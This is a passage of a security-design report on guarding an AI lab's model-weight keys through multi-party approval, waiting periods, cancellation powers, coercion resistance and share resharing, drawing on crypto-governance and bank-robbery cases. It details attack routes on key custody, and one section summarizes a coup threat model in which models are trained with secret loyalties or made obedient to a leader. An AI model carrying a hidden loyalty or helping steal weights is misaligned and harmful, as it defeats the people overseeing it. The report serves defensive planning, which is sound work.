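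The extra time lets less active stakers find out what the early objectors are worried about. LDO holders can use it to negotiate or to cancel the pending proposals. If more than 10% is still locked after 45 days, a "rage quit" begins, and Lido can't carry out any pending proposal until the objectors have withdrawn their ether.

Lido also limits how long objectors can block proposals. If they back down, a cooldown follows (five hours in the 2024 design) in which LDO holders can execute any proposal they haven't cancelled. Without the cooldown, sam and colleagues explain, a minority could block changes forever without leaving. Runtime Verification, a firm that reviewed the design, proved that objectors who don't trigger a rage quit can delay execution only for a limited time.

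In the forum discussion of Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, someone asked whether a staker could abuse the system to delay a useful change. Another participant replied that even a delay requires locking 1% of all deposits. That would be $330 million, based on Runtime Verification's figure of $33 billion for Lido's total. Objectors can't unlock their tokens for at least five hours. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* warns that those who lock a pending withdrawal may have to wait another 60 to 180 days for their money after a rage quit.

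A rich enough attacker could still trigger one rage quit after another. Lido's parameter note, *Dual Governance*, addressed this by letting LDO holders raise the five-hour minimum to as much as 48 days, up from the previous limit of 24 hours.

Northmere shouldn't copy the cooldown, which is fair only because stakers who lose the argument can leave. The company could instead let each of the first two objections add 7 days to the wait, while a third still cancels the transfer. If an attacker controlled four key-holders and one of the others was unreachable, the remaining two would have 28 days to find their colleague. But one obstructive key-holder could delay every transfer by a week.

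### Obol and ENS: a separate group that can cancel

Obol, another Ethereum project, gave a committee of three the power to cancel. The proposal passed with 4.27 million votes for and fewer than six against (Obol, 2025). The committee has one member from the Obol Association, one from the company Obol Labs, and one delegate, who votes on behalf of token holders. Any two can cancel a proposal, but only if it broke the required procedure, and they must publish their reasons.

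The first draft gave the role to the Association alone. After delegates objected, Obol created the committee, but the Association also appoints the delegate. One critic noted that the two insiders can still outvote the third member. Another participant wanted delegates to be able to overrule a cancellation, and a third replied that the committee would then have no real purpose. Obol's rules also bar a proposal that fails two votes in a row from returning for five voting cycles (about three and a half months), down from ten cycles in the original plan. A delegate had warned that a long ban would tempt people to reword a failed proposal and submit it as new. The committee decides whether a revised version is different enough to return early.

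In July 2025 an anonymous account proposed to shut down the Obol Association. According to Obol's *Committee for Cancel Role*, the account seemed to have bought just enough tokens to file the proposal, and had skipped the required discussion. All three committee members agreed to cancel the proposal, and announced their decision and reasons in advance.

Such a narrow mandate would not protect Northmere from an attacker with four stolen credentials, because the attacker could follow the procedure. The mandate would at least have to cover approvals that a key-holder denies giving. Obol's committee has only promised to keep to the limit, since its role in the software lets any two members cancel any waiting proposal.

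A separate group can still make theft much harder. If Northmere let any two of five outsiders cancel a transfer, an attacker would need to control four key-holders and four outsiders to force one through. But two outsiders could also block every transfer.

The software should let these outsiders cancel and do nothing else. ENS, which provides readable names for Ethereum accounts, designed a contract that lets its security council cancel proposals but not make them. The ordinary proposer role would also have let the council add its own proposals to the queue. Cancellation must also be final. According to a post on the ENS forum, if someone cancels a proposal only in the timelock, the separate voting contract may still treat it as approved, and anyone could queue it again.

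### Beanstalk: an emergency route that moved money

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency, could make urgent changes faster than its standard process allowed. According to the security company Halborn, a proposal with two-thirds of the votes could take effect after 24 hours through a function called `emergencyCommit`.

In April 2022 an attacker filed two malicious proposals with Beanstalk Farms, waited 24 hours, and then took out a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reports that the attacker deposited about $350 million of borrowed currency to increase their voting power. This gave them the required majority, and they executed the proposals and emptied the project's funds.

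CertiK puts the loss at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, puts it at about $77 million, but counts only assets other than Beanstalk's own.

The 24-hour wait gave little warning because the attacker didn't yet have the votes. Beanstalk's leaders admitted, in a summary quoted by The Paypers, that their way of counting votes could not withstand a flash loan. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor said the live code differed from the version it had checked, which the developers disputed.

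Nobody can borrow four key-holders' credentials for a few seconds in this way, and Northmere's wait starts only after the fourth approval. But Northmere could easily repeat Beanstalk's other mistake, which was to let a larger majority skip most of the wait. If five of Northmere's key-holders could move the weight key immediately, an attacker who deceived all five would succeed before any of them could learn the truth and object.

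### Restricting access quickly and enlarging it slowly

After the theft, Beanstalk's developers quickly switched off its governance and paused the project. Unlike `emergencyCommit`, this emergency power could not give anyone the project's money. Northmere can make the same distinction in its own emergencies by letting people restrict access immediately but requiring a wait before any action that gives someone more access.

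| Emergency | What Northmere can do immediately | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| A model behaves dangerously | Stop it on all the company's servers | Running it with new software |
| Someone may have stolen a key | Disable the key and, for a signing key, switch to the trusted spare | Destroying a weight key or trusting a new signing key |
| Fire or war threatens a site that holds weights | Move an encrypted copy and stop sending data keys to the site | Decrypting the copy anywhere the queue hasn't already approved |
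| A key-holder may be dishonest | Suspend their power to approve | Appointing a replacement or removing their power to object |

Some restrictions are irreversible, so it isn't always safe to apply them immediately. Destroying the weight key gives nobody access, but if no backup survives, Northmere can't decrypt any copy that depends on it. Northmere should therefore disable a key first and destroy it only after the usual wait.

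Moving weights normally creates a new opportunity for theft, and an attacker might invent a threat to get a drive out of a secure building. Northmere should therefore send the drive without its data key. If the machines at the backup site have already cleared the queue, Northmere can start the model there as soon as the drive arrives. If they haven't, Northmere can still send the drive immediately, but it has to stay encrypted for 14 days.

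Removing a key-holder gives the others more power, so an attacker with four credentials could use instant removal to leave too few people to cancel a transfer. This attack fails if suspended key-holders can still object. A dishonest key-holder could also keep objecting while suspended, but that would help them block a transfer, not steal the weights.

### Limits on emergency powers

Even a power that only restricts access needs limits, because someone could use it to keep a model offline. Lido's emergency committee needs more votes for its more dangerous powers. Four of its seven members can stop proposals from taking effect, but five must agree to execute a blocked proposal or switch off dual governance. Northmere could similarly let two key-holders suspend a model and require four to restart it early.

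Some powers also end on a set date. Under the ENS design, anyone can revoke the council's role after two years. Lido's emergency committee was due to lose its powers on 20 June 2026, but *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping them until June 2027. It argued that AI tools were helping people find flaws faster, including some in Lido's own software, though nobody had exploited those. All seven committee members signed statements that they would continue. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a temporary power will end, but someone has to justify extending it.

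Another of Lido's committees, Gate Seal, can pause parts of the service once. It then loses its power until LDO holders elect it again, and the pause expires unless the holders act. This is close to requiring later ratification. But the pause has to last long enough for a repair. When Lido introduced delays of variable length, sam and colleagues had to extend the pause for as long as objections kept proposals from taking effect. At Northmere, a repair that goes through the queue can take 28 days, with 7 to collect approvals, 14 to wait and 7 for the new holder to accept. An emergency suspension should therefore last at least that long, and four key-holders should be able to extend it.

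Published reasons make abuse easier to detect, as at Obol, but Northmere could not always publish them immediately. If it suspended a model because of a security flaw, a detailed notice would help attackers find the flaw. Northmere could give all seven key-holders the full reason within a day and publish it once engineers had fixed the flaw.

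## When a key-holder is forced to cooperate

Northmere's cancellation rules depend on key-holders being free to object to a transfer they disagree with. A coercer tries to remove that freedom by making key-holders approve a transfer or stopping them from objecting to it.

### Forms of coercion

The value of a 14-day wait depends on how long a coercer can keep up the pressure and who might notice in the meantime. The durations in this table are rough judgements.

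| Form of coercion | How long it can last | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Violence or captivity | Usually hours or days, occasionally weeks | Family and colleagues, once the person misses a call or a meeting |
| Holding a relative hostage | Usually hours or days | The relative's friends, school or employer |
| Threatening to harm a relative later | Months | Possibly nobody, because everyone goes about their normal lives |
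| Blackmail | Months or years | Possibly nobody, because the victim also wants to hide the secret |
| Pressure from an employer or chief executive | As long as the person works there | Colleagues, though they may fear the same boss |
| A legal order that the key-holder can discuss | Until it expires or a court lifts it | Lawyers, colleagues and perhaps the public |
| A secret legal order | Months or years | Perhaps only the key-holder's lawyer |

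A longer wait makes kidnapping harder, because the kidnapper has to guard, feed and hide the victim every day. Two more weeks make little difference to a blackmailer, who only has to keep a document. A secret legal order is also easy to maintain. If a court forbids a key-holder to mention it, the other key-holders see only an ordinary approval. Orders addressed to the company itself raise separate questions.

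### Why a wait makes coercion harder

Approving a transfer takes a few minutes, so without a wait, a gang could force four of Northmere's key-holders to approve one in an evening and have the weight key before anyone missed them. The 14-day wait means the gang must also make sure that no three key-holders object before it ends. Hurting a victim can't shorten the wait, because no key-holder has the power to do so.

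Suppose a gang holds five of the seven key-holders captive, the smallest number that defeats a cancellation. If one of them gets free, that person and the two who were never captured can cancel the transfer. Let *h* be the chance each day that someone finds and frees a given captive. The chance that the gang still holds all five after 14 days is:

```
(1 − h)^(5 × 14)
```

The table compares this with a company where one person can both approve and cancel a transfer, so the gang needs only one captive.

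| Daily chance of freeing each captive | Gang succeeds with one captive | Gang succeeds with five captives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 10% | 23% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 87% | 49% |

The last row is closer to blackmail than to kidnapping, and the wait helps much less in that case. The calculation also assumes that each captive's rescue is independent of the others'. If the gang keeps all five in one house, a single police search could free everyone, but the gang has only one location to conceal.

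The wait gives no protection if the coercer also controls the people who could cancel. Stopping someone from objecting is easier than making them approve, because it doesn't require their cooperation. Once a gang has forced four approvals at Northmere, it only has to keep one of the other three key-holders out of contact, for example by locking that person in a room. If all seven went on the same company retreat, a gang that seized the building could wait out the delay, since nobody outside could cancel.

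### Bank time locks

American banks faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century. According to a 1938 newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, robbers found out which official set the vault's combination, broke into his home after midnight, and threatened or tortured him until he revealed it.

In 1868, the lock maker James Sargent patented one way to protect a bank vault when a key-holder is coerced. His patent application, quoted by the Hagley Museum, mentions burglars forcing "the single holder of the combination" to open the vault. His design used two locks with different combinations. A bank could set it so that either lock opened the door, or so that both were necessary and two people had to open the vault together.

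A gang could still capture both people, but a time lock keeps the vault shut for a set period, such as Friday evening to Monday morning, even if someone enters the right combination. According to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*, time locks existed by 1831, but bankers were reluctant to use a lock that would also keep them out. They changed their minds after robbers kidnapped several bank managers in the late 1860s. In 1874, Sargent's company introduced the first time lock made on a large scale, according to *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*.

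The 1938 article claims that time locks defeated the robbers who attacked officials at home. It gives no figures and appeared decades after the events, so it is weak evidence of how much these attacks declined. It also reports that robbers switched to blowing safes open with dynamite. An attacker who could no longer gain anything by coercing Northmere's key-holders might likewise try to steal the weights from a server.

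Coercion still worked at some banks. In October 1878, masked burglars handcuffed the janitor of the Manhattan Savings Institution and his wife, and forced him to give up the vault's keys and combination. They then spent three hours opening an inner safe with tools. They stole nearly $3 million in securities and money, according to the New-York Tribune report reproduced in *Manhattan Savings Institution (New York, NY)*. The keys and combination would not have opened the vault if a time lock had kept it shut until the bank opened for business.

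During an 1876 raid on a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, acting cashier Joseph Lee Heywood insisted that he couldn't open the safe because of its time lock. The OCC, the US regulator of national banks, says the safe was unlocked. The robbers believed Heywood and left with $26.70, missing about $15,000, but they murdered him. To protect key-holders, Northmere has to publicize the waiting period before an attacker chooses a victim.

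A bank's time lock usually opened at the start of business, when staff and customers would be around. Northmere's waiting period could end at three in the morning, so the company should accept the final step of a transfer only during working hours, and only after someone independent has spoken to the approvers.

A lock that nobody can override can also keep its owner out. In March 1957, the main vault of a Washington bank, National Savings & Trust, didn't open on schedule, and the bank couldn't reach the $100 million inside. It suspected that the vault's custodian had set the timer wrongly, but he was in hospital after a heart attack. According to the Milken Center for Advancing the American Dream's *In the Vault*, the bank kept operating by withdrawing money from another bank across the street. Northmere couldn't borrow a weight key, but the old holder keeps access during a transfer, so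 a delayed handover wouldn't stop Northmere's work.

### Time-delay safes in pharmacies

Several Canadian provinces now require pharmacies to keep narcotics in time-delay safes. Entering the correct combination starts a timer, and the safe opens only when the timer runs out. According to Blue Line, Ontario's rule covers more than 4,900 pharmacies and bans override codes and keys. Pharmacies also put up signs about the safes, because the aim, according to the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *How do time-delayed safes make pharmacies safer?*, is to deter thieves from coming in at all.

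Blue Line gives the figures below for western Canada, and Komsic (2024) reports those for Toronto.

| Place | Year of the rule | Reported pharmacy robberies |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 2015 | 36 in 2013/14, and 2 by 2016/17 |
| Edmonton | 2022 | None, as of January 2023 |
| Calgary | 2022 | Down 80% |
| Toronto | 2023 | 60 by April 2023, and 10 by the same point in 2024 |

These are simple before-and-after counts, mostly from police and regulators who supported the safes. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because authorities tend to act after an unusually bad spell. The Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023) traces its concern to a surge in robberies in Edmonton in early 2020, and Vancouver had unusually many in 2013. British Columbia required cameras and warning signs at the same time as the safes. Pharmacy robberies did not clearly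 fall under the same rule on Vancouver Island, which already had few.

Pharmacy robberies fell sharply in several cities, so the safes probably deter them. But the counts don't show whether robbers moved to other shops, private homes or provinces without such a rule, so the effect on total crime is unclear.

Jakleen Abdelmalak, a Mississauga pharmacist whose business was robbed twice within three days, thinks a delay could put staff in more danger. In insauga's *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won’t stop everyone*, she says some robbers are already anxious when they come in, and a wait of five or ten minutes may not deter them.

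A shop thief needs to leave within minutes, but a foreign agency can plan for years, so Northmere shouldn't expect a similar fall in attacks. It can still copy the ban on overrides, because a gang that knew the chief executive had a secret code to skip the wait would target them.

### Attacks on holders of digital assets

Criminals who use violence to steal digital assets can often force a victim to send everything in minutes. Such crimes are known as wrench attacks, after a comic about beating a password out of someone instead of breaking the encryption. Olejnik notes in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that no bank handles the transfer, so the attacker only has to force the victim to make it.

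Counts for 2025 are similar. Asianet Newsable's *France Emerges As Global Epicenter For Crypto Kidnappings* cites 72 verified attacks worldwide. The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2025) reports counts of about 70 by Jameson Lopp, who keeps a long-running list, and about 60 by the analysis firm TRM Labs. CertiK (2026) counted 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same period of 2025.

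These counts miss many attacks. CertiK found 33 in France during those six months, while the French interior minister reported 77. No one can convert the totals into a risk per person because the number of people with enough assets to attract attackers is unknown.

Home invasions in CertiK's cases also rose from one to 20, and kidnappings from 12 to 16. CertiK says attackers try to give victims less time to decide and prevent them from consulting anyone, for instance by taking their phones and separating family members. CertiK sells security services to the people at risk, but its account fits how quickly digital assets can be transferred.

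The captivity in reported cases varied widely:

- In April 2026, intruders in north-west France bound a family for hours to force a transfer of about $820,000.
- Captors in another French case held a magistrate and another victim for around 30 hours.
- Kidnappers in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days until his family paid.
- An Italian man said that captors tortured him for weeks in a Manhattan townhouse to get his bitcoin, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports.

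Most of these captors would have had to hold their victims much longer to outlast Northmere's 14-day wait. But they chose their methods for assets that can move immediately, and a gang that knew about the wait would plan for it. The Manhattan case suggests that captors can hold someone that long.

Attackers sometimes target people close to the key-holder. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) reports a finding by the analysis firm Chainalysis that 25% to 30% of cases by early 2026 targeted relatives or acquaintances, up from almost none in 2021. Former colleagues are at risk too. David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, was kidnapped in 2025, about four years after leaving the company. A speaker in *Unchained Physical Attacks Are on the Rise* guessed that the kidnappers were using him to pressure Ledger's current executives.

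Chainalysis found that the share of attempts that led to a payment fell from 67% in 2024 to 49% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026. It attributes the fall to a wave of less selective attacks in France, so the figures aren't evidence that victims have begun to use delays. Even a successful theft can sometimes be reversed, unlike a leak of weights. The Malaysian authorities recovered about 2.5 million of the 3 million digital dollars the family had paid.

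### Multichain: one detained person controlled the servers

Multichain, a service that moved digital assets between blockchains, protected its users' funds with multi-party computation, which let several machines use a key together without any of them having the whole key. This should have prevented any one person from controlling the funds, but all the machines ran under the personal cloud account of the chief executive, Zhaojun, according to a company statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023).

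The company gave this sequence of events for 2023:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Chinese police detain Zhaojun and take his computers, phones and hardware wallets |
| Afterwards | The machines' operators find that they no longer have access, and the team can't fix technical faults |
| 4 June | Engineers get in with information from Zhaojun's home computer |
| 7 July | Someone moves funds abnormally, after a login from the Chinese city of Kunming |
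| 9 July | Zhaojun's sister moves about $220 million of the remaining assets to wallets she controls |
| 13 July | Police detain the sister |
| 14 July | Multichain confirms that police detained Zhaojun, and closes |

Anyone could see the movements of funds on public blockchains. Information about the detentions and the cloud account comes from the company's own statement, and the company attributed the login address to the sister. News outlets interpreted the statement differently. Blockworks' *Multichain* reported that Zhaojun and his sister were responsible for the unauthorised withdrawals, while The Block linked the sister only to the transfers of 9 July. None of these reports shows that the police forced Zhaojun to approve anything.

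Multichain kept the detention secret for 54 days. It first blamed an event beyond its control, then said it had lost contact with its chief executive. It later explained that local laws and regulations had prevented it from telling the public. A 14-day wait would have ended long before users learned of the detention, and the team had no independent way to cancel a transfer.

Northmere should therefore test its arrangements by imagining that one key-holder disappears with all their devices and accounts. If the other six can't then log in, see pending transfers and object, the seven keys don't provide the protection they appear to.

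### Countermeasures and their weaknesses

Placing key-holders in different cities and countries forces a gang to run several kidnappings at once, and one country's courts may have no power over key-holders elsewhere. However, people who live far apart are slower to notice that someone is missing, and each extra country adds another government that might pressure a key-holder. Northmere's four executives probably work in the same building, and all seven key-holders may meet at board events, so travel rules matter as much as where key-holders live.

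Northmere could also keep the key-holders' identities secret, but this would be difficult for a chief executive and impossible to guarantee for anyone else. In France, for example, prosecutors suspect a tax official of selling details of wealthy digital-asset holders, including their addresses. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the key-holders are independent of each other. A reasonable compromise is to publish which roles hold keys, and conceal home addresses, travel plans and the names of any additional people who can only cancel.

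A duress signal lets a victim appear to cooperate while secretly asking for help. For example, each key-holder could have a second PIN that produces a normal-looking approval but alerts the outside trustee. The trustee would then check on the person discreetly and ask others to object. Coercers who know about the feature may demand the normal PIN or threaten to kill a hostage if the transfer fails, and a key-holder whose child is held hostage may decide not to risk using the signal. The alert shouldn't cancel a transfer by itself, because a single key-holder could then block every transfer by raising false alarms.

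Northmere could require private confirmation instead. Each approver would have to visit a secure office on, say, the tenth day of the wait, leave their phone outside and confirm the transfer to an independent interviewer. If fewer than four confirmed, the transfer would lapse. This works well against kidnapping, because letting the victim attend risks discovery and keeping the victim away stops the transfer. It works less well if someone is holding the key-holder's child or has compromising photographs, since the threat remains while the key-holder is alone with the interviewer. An illness could also delay a legitimate transfer, and the interviewer would become another target.

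The strongest protection is to let people outside the coercer's reach cancel the transfer. CertiK recommends emergency freezes that don't depend only on the person under threat. At Northmere, the group of outsiders considered earlier could do this, since any two of them could cancel a transfer. A criminal gang may well be unable to reach two people in distant countries, but a powerful state could probably find and pressure them. Outsiders also need enough information to recognise coercion, and someone could coerce them into cancelling every transfer.

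None of these measures makes a threatened person safe. Northmere should tell key-holders to give an attacker the approval immediately rather than risk their lives. The company can accept this rule only if a few forced approvals are not enough to complete a transfer.

### When the leader is the threat

Northmere's chief executive could coerce other key-holders without physical force, because three of them are subordinates who might approve a transfer to keep their jobs.

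Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that much more than a company could be at stake. People who seize a country have usually needed soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a small group might no longer need them. The report identifies three dangers:

- **Loyalty to leaders.** A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that follow the leader's orders, including illegal ones.
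- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could train a model to serve their interests while it appears to serve everyone, and other institutions might then adopt it.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep for themselves the AI systems that are best at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

This argument is about future systems and depends on AI being able to replace the people whose refusal now matters. Exclusive access also requires a lead over everyone else. In the UK tests described earlier, leading open-weight models were only months behind closed ones, so any lead could be short. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar respond that a company using AI to automate its own research might pull ahead much faster. Thiergart and colleagues plan for a company in that position, and expect its models to be more valuable for internal research than for serving customers.

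Under a staged transfer, the chief executive could not secretly become the sole holder of the weight key, replace the other key-holders overnight or export a readable copy of the weights. The directors and trustee would learn of any such proposal and could cancel it. They could also treat an unexplained attempt to concentrate authority as a reason to investigate the chief executive.

But a leader who already controls how the company uses its models may not need a transfer. They could order staff to run a powerful model on Northmere's own servers for a political plot without a proposal entering the queue. The queue also wouldn't detect a secret loyalty that someone had added during training, and the signing key would still certify the model as genuine.

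The cancellation rule could even protect a dishonest chief executive, who could block their own removal with the support of only two subordinates. Northmere could avoid this by giving executives only two of the seven keys and outsiders the other five, so that the executives could neither approve nor block a transfer on their own. However, four outsiders could then approve a transfer that management opposed, and the executives would need an outsider's help to cancel it.

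Control over everyday use needs other safeguards. Northmere could require two people to approve any large internal run of its strongest models, with at least one of them outside the chief executive's chain of command. It could also let the directors and trustee read the usage logs directly, so the chief executive can't decide what they see. Both measures depend on people who can refuse an order without losing their jobs, so the chief executive shouldn't have sole power to dismiss them.

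## When key-holders leave, die or are replaced

Most key-holders who stop serving will do so because they change jobs, retire, fall ill or die. If a company doesn't replace them, the group can shrink until it can no longer act, while a growing number of former key-holders still have working shares.

### How a group of seven wears out

Each of Northmere's key-holders has a credential and a share. The credential lets them approve or cancel proposals, and it stops working when the company removes it from the policy. The share is one of seven pieces of the backup key, which decrypts the spare copy of the weight key. Anyone with five shares can rebuild the backup key on any computer, so Northmere can't disable a share that someone has kept.

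Suppose each key-holder independently has a 20% chance of leaving in a year, and Northmere neither replaces them nor changes the shares. The chance that a given person has left is 20% after one year, 36% after two and 49% after three. The binomial formula then gives these results for the group:

| Situation | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than four remain, so they can't approve a transfer | 3% | 22% | 47% |
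| Fewer than five remain, so they can't use the backup without a former holder | 15% | 49% | 75% |
| At least five have left, enough to rebuild the backup key | 0.5% | 6% | 21% |

The first problem is permanent, because appointing a new key-holder also takes four approvals. The percentages are probably too low for Northmere's four executives, since several could leave together after a takeover or a dispute with the chief executive. Five former holders would also need the encrypted backup, but one of them might have copied it before leaving.

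### Why a leaver can't just pass on their share

A departing key-holder who gives their share to a successor may keep a copy, and the other six shares stay the same. An attacker can also collect enough shares over several handovers. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) gives the example of a group of five in which any three shares rebuild the key. The attacker can control two members at a time and starts with members 1 and 2. Members 2 and 3 then leave and pass their shares to successors, and the attacker takes over both successors. The attacker now has shares 1, 2 and 3, enough to rebuild the key, without ever having controlled three members at once.

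### How to change the shares but keep the key

Proactive secret sharing makes old shares incompatible with new ones. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive secret sharing*, introduced the idea in 1995. The holders add random amounts to their shares in a way that leaves the secret unchanged:

1. Each holder picks a random curve that has a height of zero at x = 0, where the secret is.
2. They privately send every other holder the height of that curve at the other holder's position.
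3. Each holder adds all these heights, including their own, to their old share.
4. Once everyone has a valid new share, they erase the old shares and the numbers they exchanged.

The earlier 2-of-3 example used the secret 5 and the line 5 + 7x, keeping only remainders after division by 17. If the three holders pick the lines 3x, 6x and 4x, they add 13x in total. The new line is 5 + 20x, which is equivalent to 5 + 3x.

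| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Any two new shares still give 5. But a thief who combined holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one would get 13.

This works while the same people stay. To move the key to a different group, the old holders split their shares among the new ones. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026), a preprint about distributed services that run for many years, describes how. The transfer needs as many old holders as it takes to use the key. Each multiplies their share by the weight it has in recovery, so that the results add up to the key. Each then splits their result among the new holders with a fresh random curve, and each new holder adds up the pieces they receive to get their new share.

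Suppose holders 1 and 3 do this with their original shares, 12 and 9. Their weights are 10 and 8, so their parts are 1 and 4, which add up to 5. Holder 1 picks the line 1 + 2x and holder 3 picks 4 + 6x.

| New holder | From holder 1 | From holder 3 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (x = 1) | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| B (x = 2) | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| C (x = 3) | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 8x, so any two of them recover the secret, 5. Nobody had to rebuild the secret to create them. The new group can also have a different size or threshold.

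A dishonest old holder could ruin the result by splitting the wrong number. Sharma and Srivastava therefore require each old holder to prove that the number comes from their real share. The new shares come into use only after the group has agreed on the public values for checking them. The old holders then erase their shares.

Some methods need more of the old group to be present. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a faster method for large groups whose members come and go. If *t* + 1 shares rebuild the key, the standard version needs at least 2*t* + 1 old members at the handover. A 4-of-7 key would need all seven, so one death would prevent the handover. Northmere's 5-of-7 backup can't use this version because it would need nine. According to Hacking Distributed, the method cuts the data sent by a group of 100 from 5 gigabytes to 2 megabytes, but this main advantage hardly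 matters for seven people. The simpler method needs only five old holders, so Northmere could still use it after two deaths.

### What new shares can't undo

New shares don't disable the old ones. Blockchain Commons' *Refreshing FROST Shares* gives the example of Alice, Bob and Eve, any two of whom can sign. Alice and Bob replace Eve with Carol and create new shares. If Bob secretly keeps his old share, he and Eve can still sign together.

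At Northmere, one former holder would need four others who had kept their old shares to rebuild the backup key. If two holders left before the company reshared, they would need only three others. Northmere should therefore reshare after every departure.

A departing key-holder cannot prove that they have erased every copy of their share. Northmere can reduce the risk by keeping shares on tamper-resistant cards that never export them, and collecting each card when its holder leaves. If a holder dies, someone has to retrieve the card from their home or bank, and the family may not know what it is.

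Resharing also doesn't help if someone has already rebuilt the key, because the new shares are for the same key. Raising the threshold isn't a reliable fix either. Hacking Distributed's *Paralysis Proofs* (2018) points out that people with enough shares can always reconstruct the key, and they may have done so before the threshold was raised.

In that case, Northmere needs a new backup key. If the thief could also have copied the encrypted backup, Northmere needs a new weight key too and should re-encrypt its stored weights under new data keys.

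### Replacing one key-holder

An empty seat makes theft easier, just as an unreachable key-holder does, because an attacker with four approvals faces only two possible objectors. The attacker could also use the four approvals to appoint an accomplice to the empty seat.

While a seat is empty, Northmere should therefore let two objections cancel any proposal. Two obstructive key-holders could then block the replacement, so the company should fill the seat quickly. If the departure is planned, the leaver should stay until the successor takes over. The whole replacement could go like this:

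1. **Nominate.** A key-holder names a successor and lists what that person shares with the other six, such as an employer, a country or a type of device.
2. **Vet.** Someone other than the nominator checks the successor's identity and background. This happens before anyone files a proposal, so it doesn't use up the waiting period.
3. **Announce.** All the key-holders hear about the change in person or by phone.
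4. **Wait.** The proposal goes through the usual 14-day queue.
5. **Prove possession.** The successor signs a test message with the new credential in front of someone who has confirmed their identity.
6. **Reshare.** At least five current holders create seven new backup shares. They erase the old ones only after all seven new holders have confirmed that theirs are valid.
7. **Revoke.** The successor accepts the transfer, which replaces the old credential. Staff cancel the leaver's building passes, cloud accounts and any permission to act for someone else, and the remaining holders sign a root file without the leaver's root key.
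8. **Void pending approvals.** Any other proposal that key-holders approved before the change has to start again.
9. **Test.** The successor objects to a practice proposal, and staff check that the service rejects the old credential. Five holders also rebuild a dummy secret, because rebuilding the real backup key would expose it.

Steps 5 to 7 have to happen within the 7 days the successor has to accept, so Northmere should book the resharing session before the wait ends.

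### Ronin: a permission that outlived its purpose

The Ronin bridge moved digital assets between Ethereum and a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of the bridge's nine validators, which were computers. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine.

According to Sky Mavis, the Axie DAO, which ran a fifth validator, let the company sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission. In March 2022 attackers broke into Sky Mavis's systems, used its four validators and obtained the fifth signature through the old permission. They took about $600 million in digital assets. The company found out six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money.

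An expiry date would have ended the permission without anyone having to remember to revoke it. But the attackers would still have had four of the five signatures they needed, because one company ran four validators.

Northmere could create the same problem if a key-holder going on leave let another key-holder approve for them. That person would then have two of the four approvals needed for a transfer. The company should ban this and replace anyone who will be away for long.

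### When a new key-holder's powers should begin

In IPOR's system for managing investments, a new role-holder must wait before using their powers. IPOR recommends 14 days for an owner and 3 days for someone who changes settings. Shortening this wait wouldn't put a new owner in power any sooner, because the change takes effect only after a delay at least as long as the time it saves, as in OpenZeppelin's administrator contract. In IPOR's system, that delay is never less than 5 days.

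At Northmere, a new key-holder could object immediately but approve transfers only after 90 days. If they also had to wait to object, the seat would effectively be empty during that time. The delay gives the other six key-holders time to notice a mistake in the vetting, though any four of them would have to approve transfers in the meantime.

Northmere also needs a limit on how many key-holders can change at once. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) describes a similar tradeoff for groups of computers that maintain a blockchain. Replacing everyone interrupts the work until new groups form, while replacing only a few members at a time gives an attacker a chance to plan ahead and take over a group in a later round.

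Northmere could reasonably allow at most two of its seven key-holders to be in their first 90 days at once, because three newcomers could cancel every transfer. At 20% turnover a year, the chance of three or more leaving in a given 90-day period is about 0.5%. If that happened, Northmere could use its slower procedure for replacing the whole group, as long as four key-holders remained to approve it.

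### XZ Utils: a newcomer who waited two years

A patient attacker can outlast a probation period. XZ Utils is a set of free compression programs that many Linux systems use. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending fixes to the project. In 2022, other accounts pressed its maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over some of the work. Collin had little time and was struggling with his health. Jia Tan gradually gained his trust and was publishing releases by March 2023.

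In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. Most of the widely used Linux distributions had not yet adopted the release.

The attack took about 28 months, so a 90-day delay would have made little difference. The project's main weakness was that a person whose identity nobody had checked could publish a release alone. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but not in the project's public source repository, so comparing the two could have revealed it.

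One such newcomer at Northmere could give only one of the four approvals needed for a transfer. But an attacker with several years could try to place more people, each through a separate replacement. Northmere should have different people nominate and vet successors, and treat pressure to replace an overworked key-holder quickly as a reason for extra checks.

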